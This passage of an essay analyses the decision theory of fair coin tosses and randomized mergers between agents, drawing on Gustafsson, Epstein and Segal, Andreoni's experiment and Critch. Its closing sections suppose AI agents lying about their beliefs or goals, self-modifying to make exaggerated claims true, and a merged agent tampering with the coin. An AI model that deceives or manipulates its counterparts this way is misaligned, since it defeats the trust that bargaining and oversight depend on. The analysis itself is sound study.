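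The same method works for every quadratic rule. The coefficients on the squared terms and the cross term stay the same, while each person's separate term changes according to what they would have had in the branch that did not occur. People who had more to hope for in that branch get less weight now. The updated function is still quadratic, so society satisfies Epstein and Segal's axioms at every step and never wants a second toss. They add that a government that kept reversing its lotteries would probably lose its credibility.

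The drawback is that society can't judge a proposal only by how everyone is doing today. It must also know what they would have had if earlier lotteries had gone differently.

### The penny offer

Garrabrant's married couple also take past chances into account. They would choose Boston over Atlanta if those were the only options, but an 80% chance of moving to California for Bob's job makes Atlanta their preferred fallback. Suppose the job falls through, and someone offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny.

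A couple who judged only by what could still happen would pay. If they had already paid a penny to change their fallback from Boston to Atlanta, they would have spent two pennies to end up where they began. Decision theorists call this kind of exploitation a money pump. Garrabrant's couple decline, because Bob had a good chance of getting what he most wanted and they still count that chance even though he didn't get it. Garrabrant calls such agents updateless. They know that California is no longer possible, but they keep following the policy that was best before they found out.

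Garrabrant extends this to plans that people would have made but didn't. Suppose Bob has the offer and the couple have decided on California without ever comparing Atlanta with Boston. Then the funding for the job disappears overnight. They might ask which fallback they would have chosen if they had considered it earlier, and choose that.

This policy is harder to follow because the couple have to reconstruct the odds. With the utilities used above, whether the chance of California was 3% or 4% is enough to change the best fallback. Each spouse would have a reason to remember the odds differently.

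A recent forum post, *On The Independence Axiom*, uses Hammond's theorem to defend agents like this couple. Under the theorem, dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply the independence axiom. But an agent can avoid the money pump with dynamic consistency alone, by refusing every offer to depart from its plan, so the axiom is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. The post follows the philosopher Edward McClennen in calling such an agent resolute.

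The alternative is sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will do later and plans around it. A sophisticated couple would foresee that they will prefer Boston if the job falls through and make Boston the fallback from the start. They never change their minds, but they end up with a plan they like less than another they could have had. In a comment on the post, Elliott Thornley pointed out that this can still be a money pump in the usual sense, in which an agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. For example, the couple might pay a lawyer to bind them to Atlanta when they could have gone there without one. According to a note added to the post, Thornley is right, and only resolute agents are safe from money pumps.

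The post also recommends giving up expected utility theory altogether, which doesn't follow from this argument. If a resolute agent can violate the axiom without losing money, then the risk of losing money doesn't rule out violating it. Whether the agent gains anything by violating it depends on whether fair chances are worth having.

### Gustafsson's sequence

Ex ante prioritarianism applies a transformation such as the square root to each person's expectation, then adds up the results. Its one clear advantage over the ex post version seemed to be that it never picks an option when another gives everyone a higher expectation. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) shows that a sequence of its choices can still leave everyone with a lower expectation than another sequence would, even without trades or a second toss.

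Suppose an agent chooses between two options for Alice and Bob after a fair coin toss. The equal option gives each of them 1. The unequal option gives Alice 1.6 and Bob 0.5 after heads, and Alice 0.5 and Bob 1.6 after tails. With the square root as the transformation, the equal option scores 1 + 1 = 2. The unequal option scores √1.6 + √0.5, or about 1.97, because losing 0.5 lowers the score slightly more than gaining 0.6 raises it. The agent therefore chooses the equal option whichever way the coin lands.

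Before the coin lands, the possible plans look different:

| Plan | One person expects | The other expects | Score at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal option both ways | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Unequal option after only one result | 1.3 | 0.75 | 2.01 |
| Unequal option both ways | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.05 |

Alice and Bob both expect more from the last plan than from the first, and the agent's own rule, applied at the start, ranks the last plan highest. But an agent that applies the rule afresh at each node follows the first plan, which the rule ranked worst of the three at the start. Gustafsson proves that, for any transformation that always rises but keeps getting flatter, some numbers produce this conflict. Maximizing the product of expected utilities also produces it here, since the product is 1 for the equal option and 0.8 for the unequal one. An agent that maximizes an equally weighted sum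 avoids it, because it compares 2 with 2.1 at each node, chooses the unequal option both times, and so gives each person an expected utility of 1.05.

Gustafsson rejects the objection that the better plan isn't really available to an agent who knows it won't follow through. The only obstacle, Gustafsson argues, is the agent's own way of choosing, which is what is being examined. The fact that a rule's followers would never do otherwise doesn't excuse a bad result.

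### Where should the counting start?

A resolute agent avoids the inconsistency by scoring whole plans from a fixed starting node. It finds that the best plan is to take the unequal option whichever way the coin lands, and it follows that plan after the toss. Gustafsson objects that the choice of starting node is arbitrary. A decision tree starts wherever someone chose to start drawing it, and a larger tree would begin earlier. Epstein and Segal's updated weights also depend on a starting time, which their theory does not specify.

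Gustafsson considers two other points from which to calculate expectations. The first is the first choice an agent ever faces. But suppose Alice makes the choice after heads and Bob makes it after tails, and it would be the first choice for either of them. Each calculates expectations from that point and so picks the equal option, and together their choices again produce an expectation of 1. The second is the beginning of time, which is the same for everyone. But history could have gone so that Alice never existed, and it's doubtful that she has any level of well-being in that case. If she doesn't, she had no well-defined expectation at the beginning of time.

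Gustafsson also doubts that a resolute agent gives priority to the worse off. Once everyone knows the coin has landed heads, the agent can raise Bob from 0.5 to 1 or Alice from 1 to 1.6, and it chooses to help Alice. A defender can say that priority applies to people's expectations at the start, when they were equal. Gustafsson sees no reason why expectations that no longer hold should guide a choice between two known results. The agent also can't bind itself in advance, because the example contains no option to do so. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) has a chapter against resoluteness in general.

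Gustafsson doesn't discuss mergers, but one can argue by extension that the moment of merging is a less arbitrary point from which to measure each side's prospects. Either side can refuse until then, and each decides whether to join based on what it expects at that moment, so those expectations matter because the agreement depends on them. Both original agents exist at the time and have well-defined prospects. A single merged agent makes all the later choices, so there aren't different choosers measuring prospects from different points. The complaint about priority is also much weaker, because self-interested agents don't build a successor to help whoever is worse off. If Alice and Bob agreed to the unequal option however the coin lands, Bob has no grounds for objecting when it lands heads.

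Hill (2013) supports this in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, arguing in the context of unknown odds that dynamic consistency concerns the contingencies a decision-maker envisages and plans for, not those a theorist selects. In a merger, the relevant decision tree would then be the one the original agents had in mind when they signed.

That tree will have gaps. If something happens that neither side foresaw, the merged agent must guess what they would have agreed to, as the couple did when the job disappeared overnight. If it later merges with a third agent, which had no part in the first agreement, it will also be unclear which date counts. Starting the tree at the merger also treats all earlier luck as settled. This is normal in a bargain, but someone concerned with fairness might ask how one side came to be stronger.

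A merged agent that scores everything from the moment of merging needs to choose only one plan, and the best plan under any of the rules that favour balance also maximizes some fixed weighted sum. In both examples the weights are equal. An agent that maximizes this sum chooses the unequal options in Gustafsson's case. In Epstein and Segal's, it chooses the planned division of money, which scores 14, over giving both units to either person, which scores 13. It can carry out both plans without remembering what might have happened. But it is indifferent between letting person 1 keep the health and tossing again, since both score 14, so the designers need something besides the weights to make the original toss final.

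### Can a past chance still be a benefit?

Bradley and Stefánsson think that an agent can stick to the result of a coin toss because doing so is still the best choice after the coin lands. In their example, an official can give C a good worth 1, or toss a coin between A and B for a good worth 0.95 (0.95 here stands for any value slightly below 1). The official prefers the toss because they care about equal chances. If A wins, the official could still give C the good worth 1 instead of giving A the one worth 0.95. Either way, one person gets a good and two don't, so giving C the more valuable one looks better.

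An official who looks only one step ahead will toss the coin and then ignore the result. A sophisticated official will foresee this and give the good to C without a toss. Bradley and Stefánsson find that conclusion too pessimistic, because people often toss coins to treat one another fairly and usually respect the result.

On their account, having a chance is good for A and B in itself, however the coin lands. Giving the good to C after the toss would destroy that benefit, so the official then has a reason to give it to A. The official violates consequentialism if we describe outcomes only by who gets what, because the reason lies in the past, but formally satisfies it if we also include the chances that people had.

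This explains more than a bare commitment to the plan does, but it relies on a claim that Henning's examples put in doubt. A loser who would gladly annul the toss doesn't seem to have kept anything valuable. Bradley and Stefánsson consider their explanation compatible with another, on which the winner owns the good once the coin lands and the loser has no claim to it. Paperclip and staple AIs could accept that other explanation without valuing chances, since a contract can assign ownership.

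An agent that values fair chances also has reason to avoid some information. If the mother sees how the coin has landed before she decides which child gets heads, she can no longer use it to treat them fairly. It's best if she assigns the sides before the toss, and otherwise she shouldn't look at the coin until she has assigned them. Critics count this aversion to free information against a preference for fair chances. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that we should expect it from anyone who wants to use a coin fairly, so it can't be an independent objection.

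*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) offers a more general reason to doubt that sequences of choices can justify the axiom. It distinguishes agents that value lotteries in their own right from agents that value them only for the outcomes they may bring. If an agent values lotteries in their own right, a change of choice after a toss may serve its ends at both times, because the lotteries it faces then differ from those it faced before. If an agent cares only about outcomes, paying to bind itself or giving up a better plan is a real failure. But such an agent has no reason to deviate from its plan, so it can avoid the failure without adopting the axiom. This shows at most that violating the axiom is permissible. The paper also allows that, when only outcomes matter, satisfying the axiom is one good way to avoid such failures.

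### Do people keep to a fair draw?

Andreoni and colleagues tested whether 702 people at a university laboratory in San Diego would behave like Machina's mother. In each task, 20 numbered lottery tickets were divided between two poor families in Kenya, and the family with the winning ticket received a real donation of $10. The computer fixed the division of 10 tickets, and the participant divided the other 10. Participants saw photographs of the possible recipients but didn't know which family was which, so they had no reason to favour either.

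Suppose the computer gave 8 tickets to family A and 2 to family B. A participant who wanted equal chances at the start would give 2 to A and 8 to B, and most did something like this. The experimenters later returned to some of these decisions and revealed whether the winning ticket was among the participant's own 10. If it was, the participant could divide those tickets again without knowing which one would win. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so equal chances from this point on meant giving 5 to each family.

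Participants who had faced only the first kind of decision changed 68.3% of the allocations they could revise. Across the four main groups, the most common pattern by far was to equalize the chances at the start and then switch to 5 each, in 44.3% of cases. In another 17.2%, participants equalized the chances at the start and kept that division, as Machina's mother would. The most common pattern persisted among participants who had experience with both kinds of decision.

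These choices mostly reflected real preferences rather than tie-breaking. In a separate group, participants could raise the prize from $10 to $15 by giving all their tickets to the family they had treated less favourably, and they refused 47% of the time.

The switch is unfair when seen from the start. Family A has a 40% chance of winning with one of its original 8 tickets, plus half of the remaining 50%, so its overall chance is 65% and B's is 35%. When the computer gives A all 10 of its tickets, the same switch produces chances of 75% and 25%, the odds that Ben would get from a second toss.

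Andreoni and colleagues consider two explanations. Participants might care about overall chances but fail to keep to their plans, in which case they should welcome a way to commit to those plans. Or they might follow a simple rule, such as "when luck has made people unequal, treat them equally", and apply it to whichever tickets are still in play. In that case they should want to stay free to change their plans.

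When asked to choose, 72 participants preferred to bind themselves 40.6% of the time, preferred to stay free 30.2% of the time, and otherwise didn't mind. Participants who had never revised earlier chose to bind themselves more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid answering the same question twice. Those who had twice switched from equal chances at the start to an equal division later chose to bind themselves only 17% of the time and to stay free more than half the time. This difference weakens the support that the overall figures seem to give the first explanation.

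In a further test, 46 participants said in advance how they would divide their tickets if the winning ticket turned out to be among them. Someone who cared about overall chances would repeat the original division. Only 16% of the plans equalized the overall chances, while 57% divided the participant's tickets equally. Participants made these plans before learning anything about the draw, so a change of heart afterward can't explain the result. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule of equal treatment. In written answers, several participants said they had used the same reasoning both times, and none mentioned a conflict.

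Some participants may have failed to work out the overall odds, and Andreoni and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from principle and how much from mistakes. A similar pattern appeared when participants divided money instead of tickets, which requires less calculation. Nobody in the experiment had a stake in the result, and the revision came before either family had won, so the situation differs somewhat from the mother's. In a later experiment, reported in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) found that most people sought fair chances beforehand and that most also took account of unequal results. People who care about both will often be tempted to reopen a draw.

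The findings describe how people apply fairness and don't establish how a rational agent must apply it. They matter to anyone building a merged agent by copying human judgements of fairness. Two agents might agree to merge because each expects an even chance, then find that their successor's habit of evening things up along the way has changed the odds to 65 to 35.

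## When would agents need a coin, and would the loser accept the result?

A randomized merger is worthwhile only if the agents want a point inside a flat part of the Pareto frontier. In 2025 the commenter cousin_it argued that this would be unusual, in reply to Ngo's example of Alice, Bob and the cakes. The commenter expected that agents would face curved frontiers, where fixed weights are enough, if their preferences were more complex than a linear wish for one kind of cake.

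### How often is the frontier flat?

The forum post *Total utilitarianism is fine* calls the usual complaint about flat frontiers silly. People feel that Alice and Bob should share the cake because in real life each extra slice matters less than the last, but the example assumes that every slice matters equally. An agent with this kind of linear utility likes an even chance of the whole cake as much as a guaranteed half.

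That is a good answer to someone who merely feels sorry for whoever gets no cake, but it doesn't help Alice and Bob agree on a merger. Bob is content with an even chance because his utility is linear, but a merged agent that gives Alice slightly more weight offers him no chance.

Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, asked cousin_it why the agents wouldn't adopt the weights that match the slope of the flat part. But an agent with those weights is indifferent between every point on the flat part, so Bob would be relying on how it happens to break ties.

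Complex preferences can also leave most of the frontier flat. Suppose Alice and Bob share 100 units of resources, and each gets 10 utility from the first unit and 1 from every further unit. If Alice's weight is 0.51, the merged agent still gives Bob his first unit, because it is worth far more to him than another unit is to her, and gives Alice the other 99. Another commenter under Ngo's post gave a reason to expect something like this on a large scale. The commenter argued that the universe is so big that goals requiring only a limited amount of it are probably easy to satisfy, so the goals that matter most in a bargain are those that more resources would always advance.

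Variety in the resources does more to remove the need for a coin. Suppose there are 100 plots of land, and plot number n can produce n cakes for Alice or 101 − n for Bob. With equal weights, Alice gets plots 51 to 100 and Bob gets the rest, for 3,775 cakes each. As Alice's weight rises, she gains one plot at a time, starting with plot 50, which is worth 50 cakes to her and 51 to him. The frontier still consists of straight edges, but each edge covers only one plot, so Alice and Bob can settle for the corner nearest to their target and lose very little. If all the plots were identical, a single edge would cover all 100.

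Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, analyses a machine that serves two players and has a limited number of actions and observations. Its frontier always has straight edges, so Critch suggests adjusting the players' utility functions slightly to make it curve. This can work for a divisible resource. If each agent's utility for a share x becomes x − 0.01x², which lowers it by at most 1%, then weights between about 0.495 and 0.505 cover every possible split. But the agents still need to set the weights very precisely, and no adjustment helps with an indivisible prize, because lotteries make the frontier straight.

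Dai's paperclip and staple AIs have the same difficulty because of their thresholds. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies doesn't necessarily help them. If every threshold from 0% to 100% of the universe is equally likely, an AI's chance of success equals its share of the universe, so its utility is linear again.

cousin_it is therefore probably right about agents with many interests and many different things to divide. The need for a coin remains when one large indivisible thing is at stake, or when both agents want unlimited amounts of the same resource.

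### Uncertainty that can replace the coin

Even linear agents don't need a coin if neither knows whose goal will take fewer resources to satisfy. The commenter who expected linear goals to dominate also told Ngo that a truly linear agent would accept getting no cakes in half of all cases if it got slightly more than twice as many in the other half.

Suppose Alice and Bob each own 6 units of resources. A cake takes 1 unit for one of them and 2 units for the other, with even odds on who needs only 1. The table shows the number of cakes for Alice and Bob under three plans. The coin's results are averages over heads and tails.

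| Plan | If Alice is cheaper | If Bob is cheaper | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the resources evenly | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | 4.5 |
| Toss an unrelated coin for all 12 units | (6, 3) | (3, 6) | 4.5 |
| Serve whoever is cheaper | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | 6 |

Flipping the unrelated coin is no better than splitting the resources, because the flip often gives them to the person whose cakes take more resources to make. Giving them to the person whose cakes take fewer still gives each person an even chance of winning, and the winner always gets 12 cakes.

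A merged agent with equal weights follows the third plan without special instruction. So does an agent with any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 on Alice, because serving the person whose cakes need fewer resources produces twice as many cakes. The point (6, 6) is a corner of the frontier, well outside the line from (9, 0), where the agent always serves Alice, to (0, 9), where it always serves Bob. Sudhir's suggestion works here because equal weights would produce a tie if both people's cakes needed the same resources, and the difference in resources breaks the tie in a way that neither Alice nor Bob can predict.

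Alice and Bob should merge before they investigate the costs. Suppose they first discover that cakes for Alice are cheaper. The frontier is then a straight line from 12 cakes for Alice to 6 for Bob, and an agent that weights them equally would give Bob nothing, so he refuses to merge. They could still toss a fair coin, but then Alice would expect 6 cakes and Bob 3. Before the discovery, each would expect only 4.5 cakes from waiting and then tossing a coin, a quarter less than the 6 they would expect from merging at once. Each also has to worry that the other has already investigated.

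The odds must be fairly even too. If there is an 80% chance that Alice's cakes take fewer units to make than Bob's, she can expect 9.6 cakes under the plan and Bob can expect 2.4. Bob could expect 3.6 by keeping his own 6 units, so he refuses. He refuses whenever the chance that his cakes take fewer units is below 1/3.

A weighted coin can make merging better for both Alice and Bob. With probability 1/3, they build an agent that always serves Bob, and otherwise they build one that serves whichever of them is easier to serve. Alice then expects 6.4 cakes and Bob expects 4, compared with 5.4 and 3.6 if they don't merge.

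Outsiders can sway this agent too, as Ngo objected, though a tiny bonus is no longer enough. Suppose Bob's cakes are cheaper, and a friend of Alice's offers to pay just over half the price of each of hers. Her cakes now cost the merged agent slightly less than his, so it spends all 12 units on her, buying 12 cakes and leaving Bob with none. The friend also spends about 12 units, which would have bought Alice only 6 cakes without the merged agent's contribution.

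### When the agents disagree about the odds

The agents in these examples share beliefs about costs, but those in the second example in Dai's post on voluntary mergers don't. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, which they may try to open the next day. Each attempt costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they have different prior beliefs.

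If the AIs don't merge, each will try its own guess and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI with the average of their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, making an attempt worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. That is less than 2, so it would try neither. The original AIs can predict this, so they refuse to merge.

Tossing a coin to decide whose beliefs and goals the merged AI will have doesn't solve the problem. The winner's successor would spend one dollar on its guess and the other dollar on something else. If a second dollar is as useful as the first, this is worth 2.7 + 2 = 4.7 to the winner. Before the toss, each AI expects half of that, 2.35, which is less than it expects without a merger.

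The example works only if neither AI treats the other's confidence as evidence. If each thought the other was as good at guessing as itself, learning that they disagreed would lower its confidence to about 45%. Neither would then want to try the lock, and the merged AI's decision would suit them both.

Critch studied agents that know each other's beliefs and still disagree. To be Pareto optimal for them, a machine must use each agent's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that agent. It must also multiply each agent's starting weight by the probability that agent assigned to what the machine has observed. Over time, weight shifts toward the agent that predicts better. If the agents have the same beliefs, the machine multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

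A machine built this way would try both combinations on the safe, each on behalf of the AI that believes it is correct. If the first AI's combination opened the safe, that AI's weight would rise to at least nine times the other's, and it would get the contents.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each get utility 30 from a whole cake and 20 from half. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the machine and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob believes the reverse. The machine can give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. The last column in the table shows the expected utilities for someone who thinks the colours are equally likely.

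| Plan | Alice's estimate for herself | Bob's estimate for himself | Estimate for each at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the cake | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Toss a coin for the cake | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Give red to Alice, green to Bob | 27 | 27 | 15 |

Fixed weights can't produce the third plan, because the machine then does the same thing whatever the cake's colour. It gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and splits it if her weight is in between. Under Critch's rule with equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

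The third plan is a bet that Alice and Bob both want only because they disagree about the odds. Each expects to win with 90% probability, and they can't both be right. Whatever the true odds are, the bet gives them a total utility of 30, while a split gives them 40. A coin toss for an indivisible prize, by contrast, benefits both agents even when they agree about everything, including that each has a 50% chance of winning.

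A coin toss also happens once and gives no information about whose beliefs were better, while Critch's weights can change with every observation. Agents using these weights may still need a coin because, as Critch notes, the rule leads to some point on the right edge of the frontier, but not necessarily the one they chose.

Fixed weights can also produce the same bet, through a trick that forum users call "probability as caring". The trick is to describe both Alice and Bob as thinking the colours equally likely, but to say that Alice values cake 1.8 times as much if it is red and 0.2 times as much if it is green, and that Bob does the reverse. Their choices are the same as before, because 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A machine that gives these new utility functions equal weights will carry out the bet.

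### What stops the loser from backing out?

In the prize case with a disagreement point of (0.3, 0.3), the loser of the toss gets nothing if it keeps the agreement, but has a 30% chance of winning the prize if it breaks the agreement and fights. Ngo objected in a 2025 post that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to renege. In an earlier version of the post, Ngo also complained that a single toss gives one side priority indefinitely.

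One commenter answered the first objection with secure joint construction, a method Tim Freeman had proposed. As in the merger that Dai described, both AIs build a new AI together, check it as they build, give it all their resources, and then shut down. The losing side can't renege after that, even if it had a reason to.

A randomized merger works only if the agents hand over their resources before the coin toss. Otherwise, the loser can leave without handing anything over. But if they give everything to a merged agent that is already running, that agent may have a reason to interfere with the coin. The agents can avoid both problems by using a simple device with no goals of its own. They build two possible successors, inspect both, and give the device control of their resources. The device then reads the coin and starts the successor it selects.

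Ngo replied that joint construction solves the problem only when an agent's program contains an explicit utility function. Two agents can't combine or check their goals this way if each is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

People face a further difficulty, which Ngo illustrated with a marriage. If spouses divide up the decisions, some of their choices may conflict. They could avoid that waste by letting one spouse decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account, but once in charge, that spouse would have little reason to keep doing so. Most couples prefer to share power, and Ngo thinks countries put up with the inefficiency of democracy for a similar reason.

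Critch and Russell acknowledge the same limit. They think contracts with implicit bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still honour them after the bets are settled. They also point out that the parties usually still exist after they build an agent to serve them. Two countries that jointly own an AI would still have their armies, so the loser of a toss could attack the AI or try to seize it. Joint construction is therefore a good solution for AIs with readable goals and a willingness to shut down, but a weak one for countries.

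The complaint about permanent priority depends on how much weight the winner of the toss gets. In the example with 12 units, suppose the winner gets a weight of 0.6. The merged agent still makes cakes for whichever side's cakes take fewer units, so both sides still expect 6 cakes. The toss affects who gets cakes only when the two sides' cakes take nearly the same number of units. If the winner instead gets all the weight, each side expects only 4.5 cakes. Alice and Bob can therefore toss the coin early and lose little, as long as the winner doesn't get all the weight.

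Tossing again for every decision would avoid giving one side permanent priority, but it can be wasteful. Suppose there are two prizes, and each side values a different one at 3 and the other at 1. Separate tosses give each side an average of 2, whereas a merged agent with a weight of 0.6 on the winner of a single toss would give each side the prize it prefers, worth 3. For a single indivisible prize, the result has to be permanent.

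### Which coin, and when to toss it

Neither agent can be able to predict or influence the coin. A distant digit of π may look random, but an agent with more computing power might already know it. Instead, each agent can secretly commit to a number and let the sum decide the winner, which protects each from the other's choice. However, whoever reveals its number second learns the result first, and can refuse to reveal it after losing. The agreement should therefore count a refusal as a loss. The agents can enforce that rule only if they have already given up control of the resources.

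Some of the necessary technology exists. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* reports that cryptographic commitment devices already coordinate algorithmic agents with millions to billions of dollars at stake. It also warns that existing mechanisms have weaknesses in privacy and integrity, and that users or mediators may manipulate them.

Natural uncertainty is less trustworthy than a coin made for the purpose. In the example with 12 units, using the uncertain costs as the coin gives each side 1.5 more cakes than an unrelated coin does. But Alice may already know what her cakes will cost, or be able to change it. If she might be cheating, Bob could reasonably prefer the unrelated coin even though it yields fewer cakes.

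In Critch's model, the machine draws its random number before it receives any information and follows the chosen policy from then on. Drawing early prevents the agents from reopening the bargain as they learn more. If Alice and Bob wait until they know the costs, the one with the better prospects will want different odds.

Binding commitments can also prevent an agreement. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, notes that AIs might bind their subagents to instructions that others can inspect. This could help the AIs cooperate, but could also let them lock in incompatible demands. Suppose each AI in the prize case binds itself to accept nothing less than a 65% chance. No coin can give both that chance, so they fight, and each has only a 30% chance of winning.

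### Why would agents misstate their goals?

An agent that can't influence the coin toss can still try to get better odds by exaggerating its chances of winning a fight or, as Critch adds, how much the machine's decisions affect it.

Ngo pointed out that each side has a reason to overstate how hard it is to supply with cake. In the example with 12 units, suppose Alice convinces Bob that he has an 80% chance of being easier to supply, when the odds are really even. To compensate her, they agree to a 1/3 chance of building an agent that always serves her and a 2/3 chance of building one that serves whoever is easier to supply. Her true expectation rises from 6 cakes to 7, while Bob's falls from 6 to 4, less than the 4.5 he would expect without a merger.

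Critch's rule gives agents a reason to lie about their beliefs as well. Suppose Alice and Bob fix equal starting weights for the coloured cake and then report their beliefs. Alice is 90% sure of red but reports 21%. If the cake looks red, her weight becomes 0.21/(0.21 + 0.1), or about 0.68, and she still gets the whole cake. If it looks green, her weight becomes 0.79/(0.79 + 0.9), or about 0.47, so the machine splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her true beliefs, instead of 27, while Bob expects 18 by his.

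Inspection doesn't help if agents alter their goals beforehand. In Ngo's example, an AI that claims to get very angry without cake modifies itself to make the claim true. A commenter suggested that each AI could look for the other's original goals in records of its training, and that a very capable AI would probably know roughly what they were anyway. Ngo was doubtful, because more capable AIs would also be better at deception. Another commenter expected AIs to develop ways of revealing their inner workings when the other side does the same, since both would gain from being able to trust each other.

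Agents could also change their goals to make merging easier. One commenter worried that agents with complicated goals, including people, might simplify those goals to join a powerful coalition before they fully understood what they wanted. Ngo compared this to royal marriages, which could unite two countries because a royal family's interests are much simpler than a population's. A goal such as making as much money as possible is easy to check and combine with another, but it may also be close to linear, so the agents best able to merge could be the ones most likely to need a coin.
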